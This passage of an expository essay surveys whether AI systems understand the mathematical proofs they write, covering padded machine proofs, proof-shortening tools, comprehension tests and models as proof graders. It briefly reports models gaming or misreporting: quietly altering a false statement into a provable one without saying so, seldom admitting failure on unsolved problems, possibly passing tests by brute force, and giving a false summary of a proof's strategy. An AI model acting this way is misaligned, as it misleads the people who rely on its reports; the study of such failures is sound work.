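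Instructions strongly affect how the systems write proofs. A mild request for brevity made nearly every system more concise, and a stronger request had almost twice the effect. But the systems also started to skip difficult steps or assert them without proof. Accuracy fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points with the mild request and 10.9 with the strong one. Asking for less calculation lowered it by only 2.3 points. The systems' ranking stayed much the same under most of these instructions, so each system kept some of its usual style.

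GPT-OSS-120B was the judge for most of these measures and also one of the systems under test. On 200 sampled solutions, its judgments of whether a proof was correct and complete were 93.5% accurate, measured against GPT-5.4's verdicts after people had settled the disagreements. Such checks can't determine how much detail a proof should contain, so Petrov and colleagues don't treat shorter proofs as better. It is also hard to say how unusual a ratio of 3.5 is without the ratio for human solutions to the same problems.

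In a comparison of the techniques that people and machines used, an average of 24% of the machines' correct solutions used a technique that appeared in none of the collected human solutions. In geometry the systems often used coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers.

### Which earlier results a proof cites

Two proofs of similar length can build on quite different results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through all the propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The models could cite Euclid's definitions, his postulates, his common notions (for example, that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another) and any earlier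 proposition, but they could not see Heath's proofs.

Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number of different citations that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.68 between two runs of Opus and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Opus also cited results from further back in the book, even when the researchers counted only citations of propositions. They call this style "building from the ground up".

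One proposition in Book V states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The machine proof goes back to the definition of proportion. By this definition, the ratios a : b and c : d are equal if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (as larger, equal or smaller) in the same way as mc compares with nd. The two proofs share no citations. The machine proof has an advantage here, because Euclid assumes without proof that a magnitude in the required proportion exists.

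The way the study collected citations probably inflates the gap. The models had to list every element they used, while the human list contains only the references recorded with Heath's text, and that text leaves many obvious premises unstated. The study's totals give an average of about 4.1 citations per proposition for Heath and 7.7 for Opus, so even if every Opus list had included all of Heath's citations, the overlap would have been only about 4.1/7.7 ≈ 0.53.

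The same totals make the 40% less striking. For each proposition it proves, Opus cites about 3.1 definitions, postulates and common notions, against 0.5 for Heath. But it also cites more propositions, about 4.6 against 3.5. So on the whole, Opus cites basic premises in addition to propositions rather than in place of them.

Li and colleagues also had a model classify the proofs, and two human experts checked part of its work. They found that about 68% of the Opus proofs follow the same logical path as Heath's at a different level of detail, for example by citing common notions that Heath leaves implicit. Another 5% have exactly the same citations. Only 27% take a different route, compared with 7% for Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. In those Opus proofs, about 47% of the citations missing from Heath's proofs are to results that his own citations depend on. The proofs that take a different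 route are better evidence of a distinct style than the overall overlap is, because a longer list of premises alone wouldn't put a proof in this group.

To see whether the models would change their style, Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature propositions that it could cite from earlier in the book. The effect was negligible, at 0.047 standard deviations. They conclude that the tendency to cite fewer advanced results is intrinsic to how the model constructs proofs. But if the model still had to list every premise, it would have kept listing common notions whichever propositions it preferred. Giving the model access to the statements of propositions from earlier books had a larger effect, about 0.2 standard deviations. The models may therefore have cited fewer advanced results in the main runs partly because they had less information about them.

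The comparison uses only one human text, Heath's Euclid. Two mathematicians who proved the propositions independently might differ from each other as much as they differ from Heath. If several people wrote proofs and listed every premise, under the same instructions as the models, the results would show how much of the gap is due to the machines.

### Purpose, automation and instructions

All five studies measure the text, so none of them directly tests whether the system understands the proof. Even a simple measurement, such as how much longer machine proofs are, depends on what they are compared with.

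| Comparison | Machine length ÷ human length |
|---|---|
| Steps per theorem, OpenAI and human research projects (Aryal) | 0.9 |
| Steps per theorem, OpenAI and Mathlib (Aryal) | 1.5 |
| Words per proof, three models and Heath's Euclid (Li and colleagues) | 1.2–2.2 |
| Tokens per proof, AI-written and human-written libraries (Asher and Pellegrino) | 1.3–4.9 |
| Length for statements of similar length, OpenAI's agents and people (Barlark) | about 20 |

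The first two rows use the same machine proofs. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's but slightly shorter than those people wrote for particular research results, so the purpose of a proof can explain why OpenAI's have more steps than Mathlib's. Purpose explains less of the waste, because OpenAI's proofs also have more surplus claims and lower realized compression than the human research projects.

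An automated tactic such as `omega` may add a certificate of hundreds of nodes to the proof term that the kernel checks, but someone reading the source code sees only the word `omega`. Node counts can therefore exaggerate how much there is to read. They also leave out the effort of working out why `omega` succeeded, which may be considerable if the author hasn't explained it.

The effect of instructions is hardest to assess for OpenAI's release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI asked for short proofs, reusable lemmas or just a correct result. A system whose proofs only have to pass Lean's checks isn't penalized for repeating an argument or making a lemma private. Mathlib's contributors also have to satisfy reviewers, who can ask for a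 shorter proof or a more general lemma before accepting the work.

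## Whether a convoluted proof shows a lack of understanding

Many readers who struggle through a padded machine proof conclude that the system didn't understand what it was writing. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Anyone who grasps a proof's structure can present it without padding.
2. Anyone who can do this will.
3. The system's proof is padded.

So the system doesn't grasp the proof's structure.

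The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The measurements of machine proofs show that the third premise holds to very different degrees. The first two are more doubtful.

### Grasping a proof and presenting it well

If presenting a proof without padding only means leaving out the useless lines, the first premise is nearly true by definition. Someone who knows what each step is for could cross out the lines about odd functions in the padded proof that 6 divides n³ − n.

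Good exposition takes more than that, because the writer also has to choose an order, guess what readers already know and warn them about the hard parts. Tao's essay reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that a younger and "very frustrated" Tao had covered in notes. Tao eventually came to understand how Bourgain thought and sought out his papers. Nobody would infer from Tao's difficulties that Bourgain, a Fields medallist, hadn't understood his own argument. As Cohn acknowledges, human work often goes through a messy stage too.

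A roundabout argument is a different fault from padding. A student can understand the remainder proof completely without thinking of factoring n³ − n. Similarly, ChatGPT's seven-page hardness proof suggests that it didn't know a better argument, such as the two-page one a researcher found afterwards, but it may still have fully understood the proof it gave.

### What systems are rewarded for

People who can write clearly usually have reasons to do so, since referees complain about padding and writing out seven pages is tedious. Gamburd (2026) argues in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that a model trained against a proof checker has no such reasons.

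In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also blame this kind of training for correct but bloated proofs. Their example is a Lean proof of a 2025 Olympiad problem by the system Seed-Prover. The proof is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version, though some of the extra length comes from writing in Lean at all.

The same model can also write well or badly depending on how people use it, as GPT-5.5 Pro did in First Proof. So the second premise is false for many systems in ordinary use.

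The reasons behind a proof may also be recorded outside the published text. For OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, an AI model read the original working behind a dozen machine results and wrote an account of how each proof came about. One chapter concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of d dimensions when d is large. A standard method gives upper limits on the density, and the aim was to find how low those limits can go. According to the chapter, the first approach used the overall size of a certain function and showed only that the limits can't fall below roughly 0.583ᵈ. Better estimates wouldn't have helped, because overall size doesn't show where the function is negative. An argument that accounted for this raised the figure to roughly 0.658ᵈ, which is the exact threshold.

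That is the sort of explanation Poincaré wanted. But the model wrote it afterwards, with the finished papers available, so the plan it describes may not be the one that led to the proof. Better evidence would be a passage in the original working where the model gives this reason before changing its approach.

### Asking for a shorter proof

A fairer test would give the system its own valid proof and ask it to cut unnecessary steps, reorganise the rest and explain what each part is for. Researchers have concentrated on the cutting, and have mostly used a different system from the one that wrote the proof.

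An early example is ImProver (2024), which prompts the general-purpose model GPT-4o and shows it what remains to be proved at each point. According to Gu and colleagues, such methods can shorten human-written Lean proofs but are ineffective on the long ones that trained provers produce. Their own system, ProofOptimizer, first deletes commands that change nothing. A small language model they trained for this task then proposes shorter versions. Lean checks these, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round.

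| Machine-written proofs | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after | Cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems | 334 | 75 | 87.9% on average |
| 75 from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% on average |
| 4 from the 2025 Olympiad | 22,665 | 11,737 | 44–54% |

Long proofs shrank less than short ones, so the total text fell by only 78% in the first set and 45% in the second, but this still means that much of it was unnecessary.

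The results don't show that the small model understood the shortened proofs. For the first two sets, it proposed up to 2,432 versions of each proof over eight rounds, and Lean checked them. Some of the shortened proofs replace a fast argument with a brute-force check of cases, which is shorter to write but takes more computation. A reader who wants to know why the theorem holds might prefer the longer version.

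Simplification can be even more mechanical. In the 1980s Stan Letovsky wrote a system that used fixed rules to find familiar patterns in programs and replace each with a library call. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that machine proofs may likewise have equivalent versions that are easier to understand.

Gu and colleagues came closest to testing self-revision when they gave failed simplifications to Goedel-Prover-V2, which had written the original proofs in the first two sets. It repaired 2,840 of the miniF2F attempts, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Only 137 were shorter than the best version ProofOptimizer had found, even after the automatic removal of useless commands. However, the prover was asked to fix errors, so these results are weak evidence of what it could do if asked for a clear proof.

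Anyone who runs the full test must decide what counts as the same system. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that a user showed Claude Fable 5 a result the model had helped to find. Fable replied that the discovery came from a different conversation that it didn't remember. Researchers should therefore test the model both with its original working and with only the finished proof.

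*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Kevin Buzzard's view that people understand a result when they could regenerate it from its idea. Testers could also apply this criterion to an AI system. The system would write one paragraph on the proof's main idea, and a fresh copy would try to rebuild the proof from that paragraph. Other copies would try without it, since a strong model might find the proof anyway. If the paragraph made no difference, it probably didn't contain the idea.

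### Readable proofs from a simple program

A readable proof doesn't show understanding either. Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers showed this with a program described in *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (2017). It proves elementary facts, mostly about spaces with a notion of distance, such as that the intersection of two open sets is open. The program works through a fixed list of moves, such as expanding a definition or applying an assumption, and makes the first one that fits. A separate component turns the moves into ordinary mathematical prose.

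In 2013 Gowers posted five problems on his blog with three solutions to each, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. He first asked readers to comment on the writing, without mentioning a computer. He then told them about the program and asked them to vote on which solutions it had written. Roughly half the voters chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing.

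The poll was informal and used textbook exercises. Voters identified the program's proof more often than chance would predict, but many picked a student's instead. The program does more than recite, since the steps described in its text are ones it actually took. Yet it has almost none of the other abilities on Avigad's list. It can't identify the key step, generalise the theorem or answer a question about the proof.

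Tao warns that polished AI writing may make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human drafts usually keep some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. It also gives them some evidence of what the author found hard, and polishing removes that evidence.

### Ideas that people found afterwards

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to understand even though it contained no padding. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is one-to-one near every point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if this determinant is a non-zero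 constant. With one variable the answer is yes, because the only polynomials whose derivative is a non-zero constant have the form ax + b.

On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a map in three variables, written in 216 characters. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, quickly confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle.

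Checking that the map was a counterexample didn't explain why it worked. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) points out that the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, but all of them cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the cancellation looked like a "massive miracle". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

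An explanation appeared within a day. In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) credits it to an online comment by Andy Jiang, who had also used AI. Tao then worked out a more elementary version, using a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

Tao's version starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways:

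- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one sends three inputs to the same output, but it can still be one-to-one near each input. A small change to the factors moves their roots only slightly, so if the linear factor's root is not also a root of the quadratic, we can tell which root belongs to which factor.

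The two factors together have five coefficients. One condition keeps their roots apart and fixes how they are scaled, and another fixes one coefficient of the product. This leaves a three-dimensional set of inputs, which a polynomial change of coordinates turns into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proved this last step by calculation on his blog, What's new, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Van Dobben de Bruyn later derived it from a general theorem, without using AI.

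Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found a different way to derive the counterexample. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) uses the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can factor. The polynomial x + x²y + x³z factors as x(1 + xy + x²z), so any map that has it as a component and has a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant is a counterexample. Van den Essen made the simplest available choice for the other two components at each step, solved for the remaining coefficients and arrived at Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled. However, he knew where to start because he had already seen that a component of Alpöge's map factors.

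In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) traces how the counterexample led to an infinite family of others a day later and then to counterexamples in every dimension above two. The Next Web reported that Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, argued in July that the counterexample reveals almost nothing, but these later results count against that view.

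None of this shows whether Claude had the idea. It might have started from products of polynomials, made simple choices as van den Essen did, or searched through many maps with a convenient form, and the post would have looked the same. Gamburd reports that Gowers has proposed asking whether a machine's method comes to seem natural with hindsight. That is a good test of the mathematics, but people can work out for themselves why a method is natural, even if the machine didn't know.

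People also simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a machine-found refutation in October, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So the first proof was more complicated than necessary. But the researchers had an advantage over the system because they already knew the hypothesis was false.

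### First proofs and right proofs

Tao divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, and then other mathematicians digest and accept it. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, the result becomes part of the field's standard theory. Mathematicians find its natural generality, its connections to neighbouring results and "its right proof rather than its first proof".

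The right proof of a theorem, as distinct from the first, is the one that textbooks eventually teach. Finding it can take many people a long time. The Jacobian counterexample went from generation to the beginnings of digestion in two days, but Tao considers canonicalization the slowest stage and the one least suited to AI.

People who argue that padding in a machine proof shows a lack of understanding often compare texts at different stages of revision. Mathlib's proofs have been reviewed, and textbook proofs have been refined over decades of teaching, while a machine proof may be the first draft of a new result. The system might understand the argument well without having found the best proof, as often happens with human authors.

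### How much padding should count

Padding is evidence against understanding only if it is less likely when the system grasps the proof than when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their odds that the system grasps the proof by

P(padding, if it grasps the proof) ÷ P(padding, if it doesn't).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a system understands its proof, then finds padding in it. If the system only had to satisfy a checker, padding is likely whether or not it understands. With illustrative probabilities of 0.8 if it understands and 0.9 if it doesn't, the reader's estimate falls only to 47%. Now suppose someone asked the system to revise its own valid proof for a mathematician, gave it plenty of time, and explicitly told it to remove anything unnecessary. If it still leaves padding, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate falls to 20%.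 Nobody has measured these probabilities for any system, but the instructions clearly matter more than the number of surplus lines.

A request for brevity in the first draft falls somewhere between these cases. Petrov and colleagues found that systems made more mistakes when they had to be brief, so a system might reasonably keep extra detail to avoid mistakes. Shortening a finished proof is less risky, because the system can check each cut with Lean or against the original.

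Some kinds of padding are stronger signs of misunderstanding than others. Explaining that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1 suggests a poor sense of what readers need, but the writer may still know exactly what the line is for. A long estimate that the proof never uses is more worrying, especially if the system keeps it after being asked to remove unused material. A false summary of the strategy, like the one a referee suspected in ProofCouncil's computability solution, is worse still, because someone who understands the proof should know its strategy.

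## Testing understanding with questions about a given proof

Lecturers have long faced a version of this problem, because a student can memorise a proof and write it out in an exam without understanding it. Education researchers have therefore developed comprehension tests, which are sets of questions about a given proof. A student who has only memorised the proof should fail them.

### Seven kinds of question

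These tests usually start from the model that Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012) proposed in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, which has seven kinds of question. Three come from an earlier model for school geometry and cover what the statements in a proof mean, their logical status and how they follow from one another. The other four cover the proof's main ideas, its parts, its methods and its relation to examples. Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, call the first three kinds local and the other four global.

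The table has a question of each kind except transfer, all about the factoring proof that 6 divides n³ − n. The reciter has memorized the proof's text without understanding it.

| Kind | Question | Good answer | Reciter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | The number 1 divides both 2 and 3, so what does "no common factor" mean? | No whole number greater than 1 divides both | 2 and 3 have no common factor |
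| Logical status | Is "one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3" an assumption about n? | No, it is true of all integers; the proof only assumes that n is an integer | It comes after the factorisation |
| Justification | Why does it matter that 2 and 3 have no common factor? | Without that, the last step could fail: 4 and 6 both divide 12, but 4 × 6 = 24 doesn't | Because they have no common factor, 6 divides the product |
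| Summary | What is the main idea, in one sentence without symbols? | The expression is a product of three neighbouring integers, which must include an even number and a multiple of three | Six divides the expression for every integer |
| Modular structure | Which two parts of the proof could swap places? | The arguments for 2 and for 3, since both use the factorisation but neither uses the other | The order is the factorisation, then 2, then 3, then 6 |
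| Illustration by example | How does the proof work for n = 10? | 990 = 9 × 10 × 11, where 10 is even and 9 is a multiple of 3 | 10³ − 10 = 990 = 6 × 165 |

For a transfer question, the reader has to use the method on a different problem, such as the product of four consecutive integers.

All the reciter's answers are true, so a lenient marker might accept some of them. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues noticed that students can sometimes answer by matching symbols in the text. To prevent this, they suggest showing students a poor choice and asking why the proof wouldn't work with it. For example, an examiner could ask why the remainder proof divides n by 6 rather than 4. With 4, the same algebra would show only that n³ − n and r³ − r differ by a multiple of 4.

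Mathematicians also mentioned recognising where a proof stops being routine and why the obvious approach fails, two abilities that the model leaves out. Questions about where a proof stops being routine would suit machine proofs well, because First Proof's referees often found routine steps worked out in full and the hard ones skipped.

The research group later wrote multiple-choice tests on three proofs and gave each test to between 152 and 201 students. The ability to summarise a proof is hard to test with multiple-choice questions, because a student who can recognise a good summary may not be able to write one. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, instead had students write summaries, which judges compared two at a time.

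The questions can be hard even for people who have studied the material. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) reports an average score of around 75% among third-year students at Edinburgh. There is also some evidence that such tests measure understanding. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an experiment that trained students to explain a proof to themselves as they read. The trained students did significantly better on a comprehension test than untrained students, without spending significantly longer reading.

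### Deletions and planted errors

Two more kinds of question suit machine proofs, which may be padded or contain a mistake in a routine line.

In a deletion question, the examiner asks which steps could be removed without damaging the argument. In the padded proof that 6 divides n³ − n, the lines about odd functions, differences and positive values can all go. Another reader might instead delete the six cases and keep the lines about odd functions and differences, which nearly prove the result on their own. The examiner should therefore ask for reasons as well as a list of lines.

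If the proof is in Lean, a program can mark the answer by deleting the chosen lines and running the kernel again. A model with access to Lean could pass by trying every possible deletion, so it should have to answer without running code. Automation can also distort the result, because a command such as `omega` may re-prove a deleted fact that the argument needs, and the file will still pass.

When Petrov and colleagues had a model shorten a proof, they were in effect giving it a deletion task. They found their measure robust to the choice of shortening model, so different models seem to treat roughly the same amount of text as superfluous, though they could still cut different lines.

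In a planted-error question, the examiner changes a valid proof so that one step fails, and the reader has to find that step and explain what is wrong. Suppose the factoring proof ended with "So 2 and 3 both divide the product. Whenever two numbers divide an integer, so does their product, and therefore 6 divides it." The theorem is still true, so trying different values of n won't reveal the mistake. Someone who understands the proof can point to the false general rule, give a counterexample and restore the condition that the two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. Someone who had memorised the original could find the altered line by comparing the two texts, so the examiner should also reword some of the sound lines.

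A proof can contain several errors, and it isn't always obvious which one counts as the right answer. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives credit for identifying the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable, and scores this separately from deciding whether the proof is valid. But Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, point out that machine proofs often contain minor slips before the serious mistake. Their experts therefore read to the end and distinguished errors that an author could easily fix from those that ruin the argument. An examiner who plants an error knows where it is, but must check that the original proof had no others.

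A knowledgeable reader may fill in an omission without noticing it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to reject falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a definition that at least one simpler model had correctly rejected, possibly because they knew enough to complete the definition themselves. Mathematicians fill gaps in the same way when they read each other's papers, so overlooking an omission is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than accepting a false statement.

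### How well language models judge proofs

Nobody seems to have published results from asking language models these seven kinds of question. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models judge whether a proof is valid. These experiments mainly test whether models can tell a justified step from an unjustified one, and provide little evidence of whether they could summarise the argument or divide it into parts.

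In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, which tested models as graders. They took solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should each lower the mark by a certain number of points out of 7. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

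A model can deduct the right number of points for the wrong reason, so its mark doesn't show whether it found the error. A single attempt may also understate what a model can do. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark and then judge the defences, making more attempts on the promising ones. This raised a standard measure of agreement with the experts by 26% over the best earlier grading method.

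Kong and colleagues also checked the models' reasons. They collected 888 machine-written proofs at university level, had experts analyse each one, and then asked 11 models whether the proofs were valid and why. The table gives the results for five of the models as percentages, along with how often each model could prove undergraduate theorems itself.

| Model | Theorems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
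|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved more theorems than DeepSeek but rejected only about half as many flawed proofs, so a model that writes proofs well doesn't necessarily read them well. Across all 11 models, the rate of correct rejections fell by an average of 12.3 points when the model also had to explain the error correctly.

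These figures probably understate how well the models judge ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Models did much better on an earlier and easier collection. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 13 judges with backgrounds in Olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 proofs that six models had written for competition problems. GPT-5 then judged 292 of the proofs and agreed with the human verdict on 89.3%, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. When two people judged the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and each judge errs with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5%.

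GPT-5 was therefore about as good as a human judge on these proofs. But only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge who rejected all of them would have scored 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

Three of the four models that judged their own proofs were worse at it than at judging other models' proofs.

| Model | All proofs judged correctly | Its own proofs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
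| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 81.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.4% |

A model that overlooks a gap while writing a proof may well overlook it again while reading, and human authors have the same trouble with their own work, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand other systems' proofs better than their own. The models also rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

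There is less evidence on whether models can repair flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues produced about 1,200 repaired proofs by giving models an expert's suggestions for correcting their mistakes. The experts had already found the errors, which is much of the work of repairing a proof. Strong models then judged which repairs had succeeded, and the number of successes doesn't give a success rate without the number of attempts. A better test would measure how often a model finds and fixes a planted error without help.

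### Potemkin understanding

A model might answer a question about a definition perfectly without understanding the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

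Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Suppose that students who misunderstand "multiple of 6" always confuse it with either "even number" or "multiple of 3". An examiner then needs to ask only whether 8 and 9 are multiples of 6. Anyone who says no to both must have the right concept. The researchers call a smallest set of questions like this a keystone. But a model might have confused "multiple of 6" with "multiple of 12", which no student does. It would also say no to both questions, and its mistake would show only when someone asked about a number like 18.

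More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each case as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and f\* is the right interpretation. A set S of cases is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S must be f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone but differs elsewhere.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly and measured how often it failed.

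| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Generation | Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 |
| Editing | Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

The classification rate is the error rate doubled, so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 28% of these questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three rates, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rate.

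Its other objections are stronger. The study has no human baseline, and students do memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this by running a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Its performance on further questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that the choice of a definition as the test explains the gap, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

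They also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was later asked to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases and o3-mini's in less than 2%.

All the models in the study are now old, and no one appears to have repeated it with models from 2026. Recent studies of related gaps have mixed results. *KLEAR* (2026), a test in Korean, holds the required knowledge fixed and varies how much the model has to do with it. None of the eight models did better on the most demanding questions than on those one level below. Even when given the knowledge, the models answered between 6% and 37% of the most demanding questions wrongly.

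*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of language models on stories about what people know and believe. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. On a second set the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at applying than at identifying. A large gap on one test may therefore be due as much to the test as to the model.

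In mathematics, *CORE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could state the rational root theorem but not use it properly. The model could also correctly state the relevant concept for most of the exercises it had failed because of a conceptual error. The researchers looked only at failures, so this doesn't show how often the model could use a concept it had stated. According to *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), models often apply Pythagoras's theorem when a problem contains the words "right triangle", even if the triangle has no right angle. A model that does this could recite a proof's assumptions without noticing that one of them fails.

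### Threats to validity

The proof that 6 divides n³ − n is a standard exercise, so a model may have seen every question in the table above, with its answer. *Proof Comprehension Tests*, a web page that collects and distributes such tests, is convenient for lecturers but makes this more likely. Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the official solution along with the proof to see whether it helped. Accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points, so having seen the solution probably doesn't help much in judging someone else's proof. It could help far more with a question whose exact answer is in the training data. Examiners can avoid this by writing new questions about new proofs, such as those in OpenAI's October release, though few people understand such a proof well enough to write good questions.

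Models may also agree too readily with what a question implies, and report an error in a valid proof because the examiner asked where the error is. Examiners should therefore include some valid proofs and tell the model that any given proof may be valid. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model is asked to prove a false statement. Its scoring rules give only partial credit to a model that changes the statement into something provable without saying so. A similar rule would suit planted errors, because a model that repairs a step without mentioning it hasn't told the reader that the step was wrong.

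Fluent answers can mislead markers, especially if the markers are models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer more detailed explanations whether or not they are correct, and tests for this by adding persuasive comments to wrong formal proofs. Many studies still use models as judges. GPT-OSS-120B, which did most of the judging for Petrov and colleagues, rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' harder collection. It does much better with an expert's answer to compare against. When Kong and colleagues had it mark the other models' explanations this way, its marks matched experts' marks 96.7% of the time.

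People sometimes check a judge's verdicts, but they may check only a few. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a collection of research-level theorems in computer science, used three copies of GPT-5.5 to vote on each proof. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. Even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. Answers about planted errors take less judgment to grade because the examiner already knows where the mistake is, although someone still has to read the explanation.

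Researchers chose these questions because they separate students who understand a proof from students who don't. The hardest problem, raised by Mancoridis and colleagues, is that the questions may not do the same for machines. For example, students find it hard to keep a long proof in mind, so a question about which lemmas depend on which others can show who has organised the material. A model given the whole text might answer by searching for each lemma's name. A model could also fail a question because of a quirk that has little to do with the proof.

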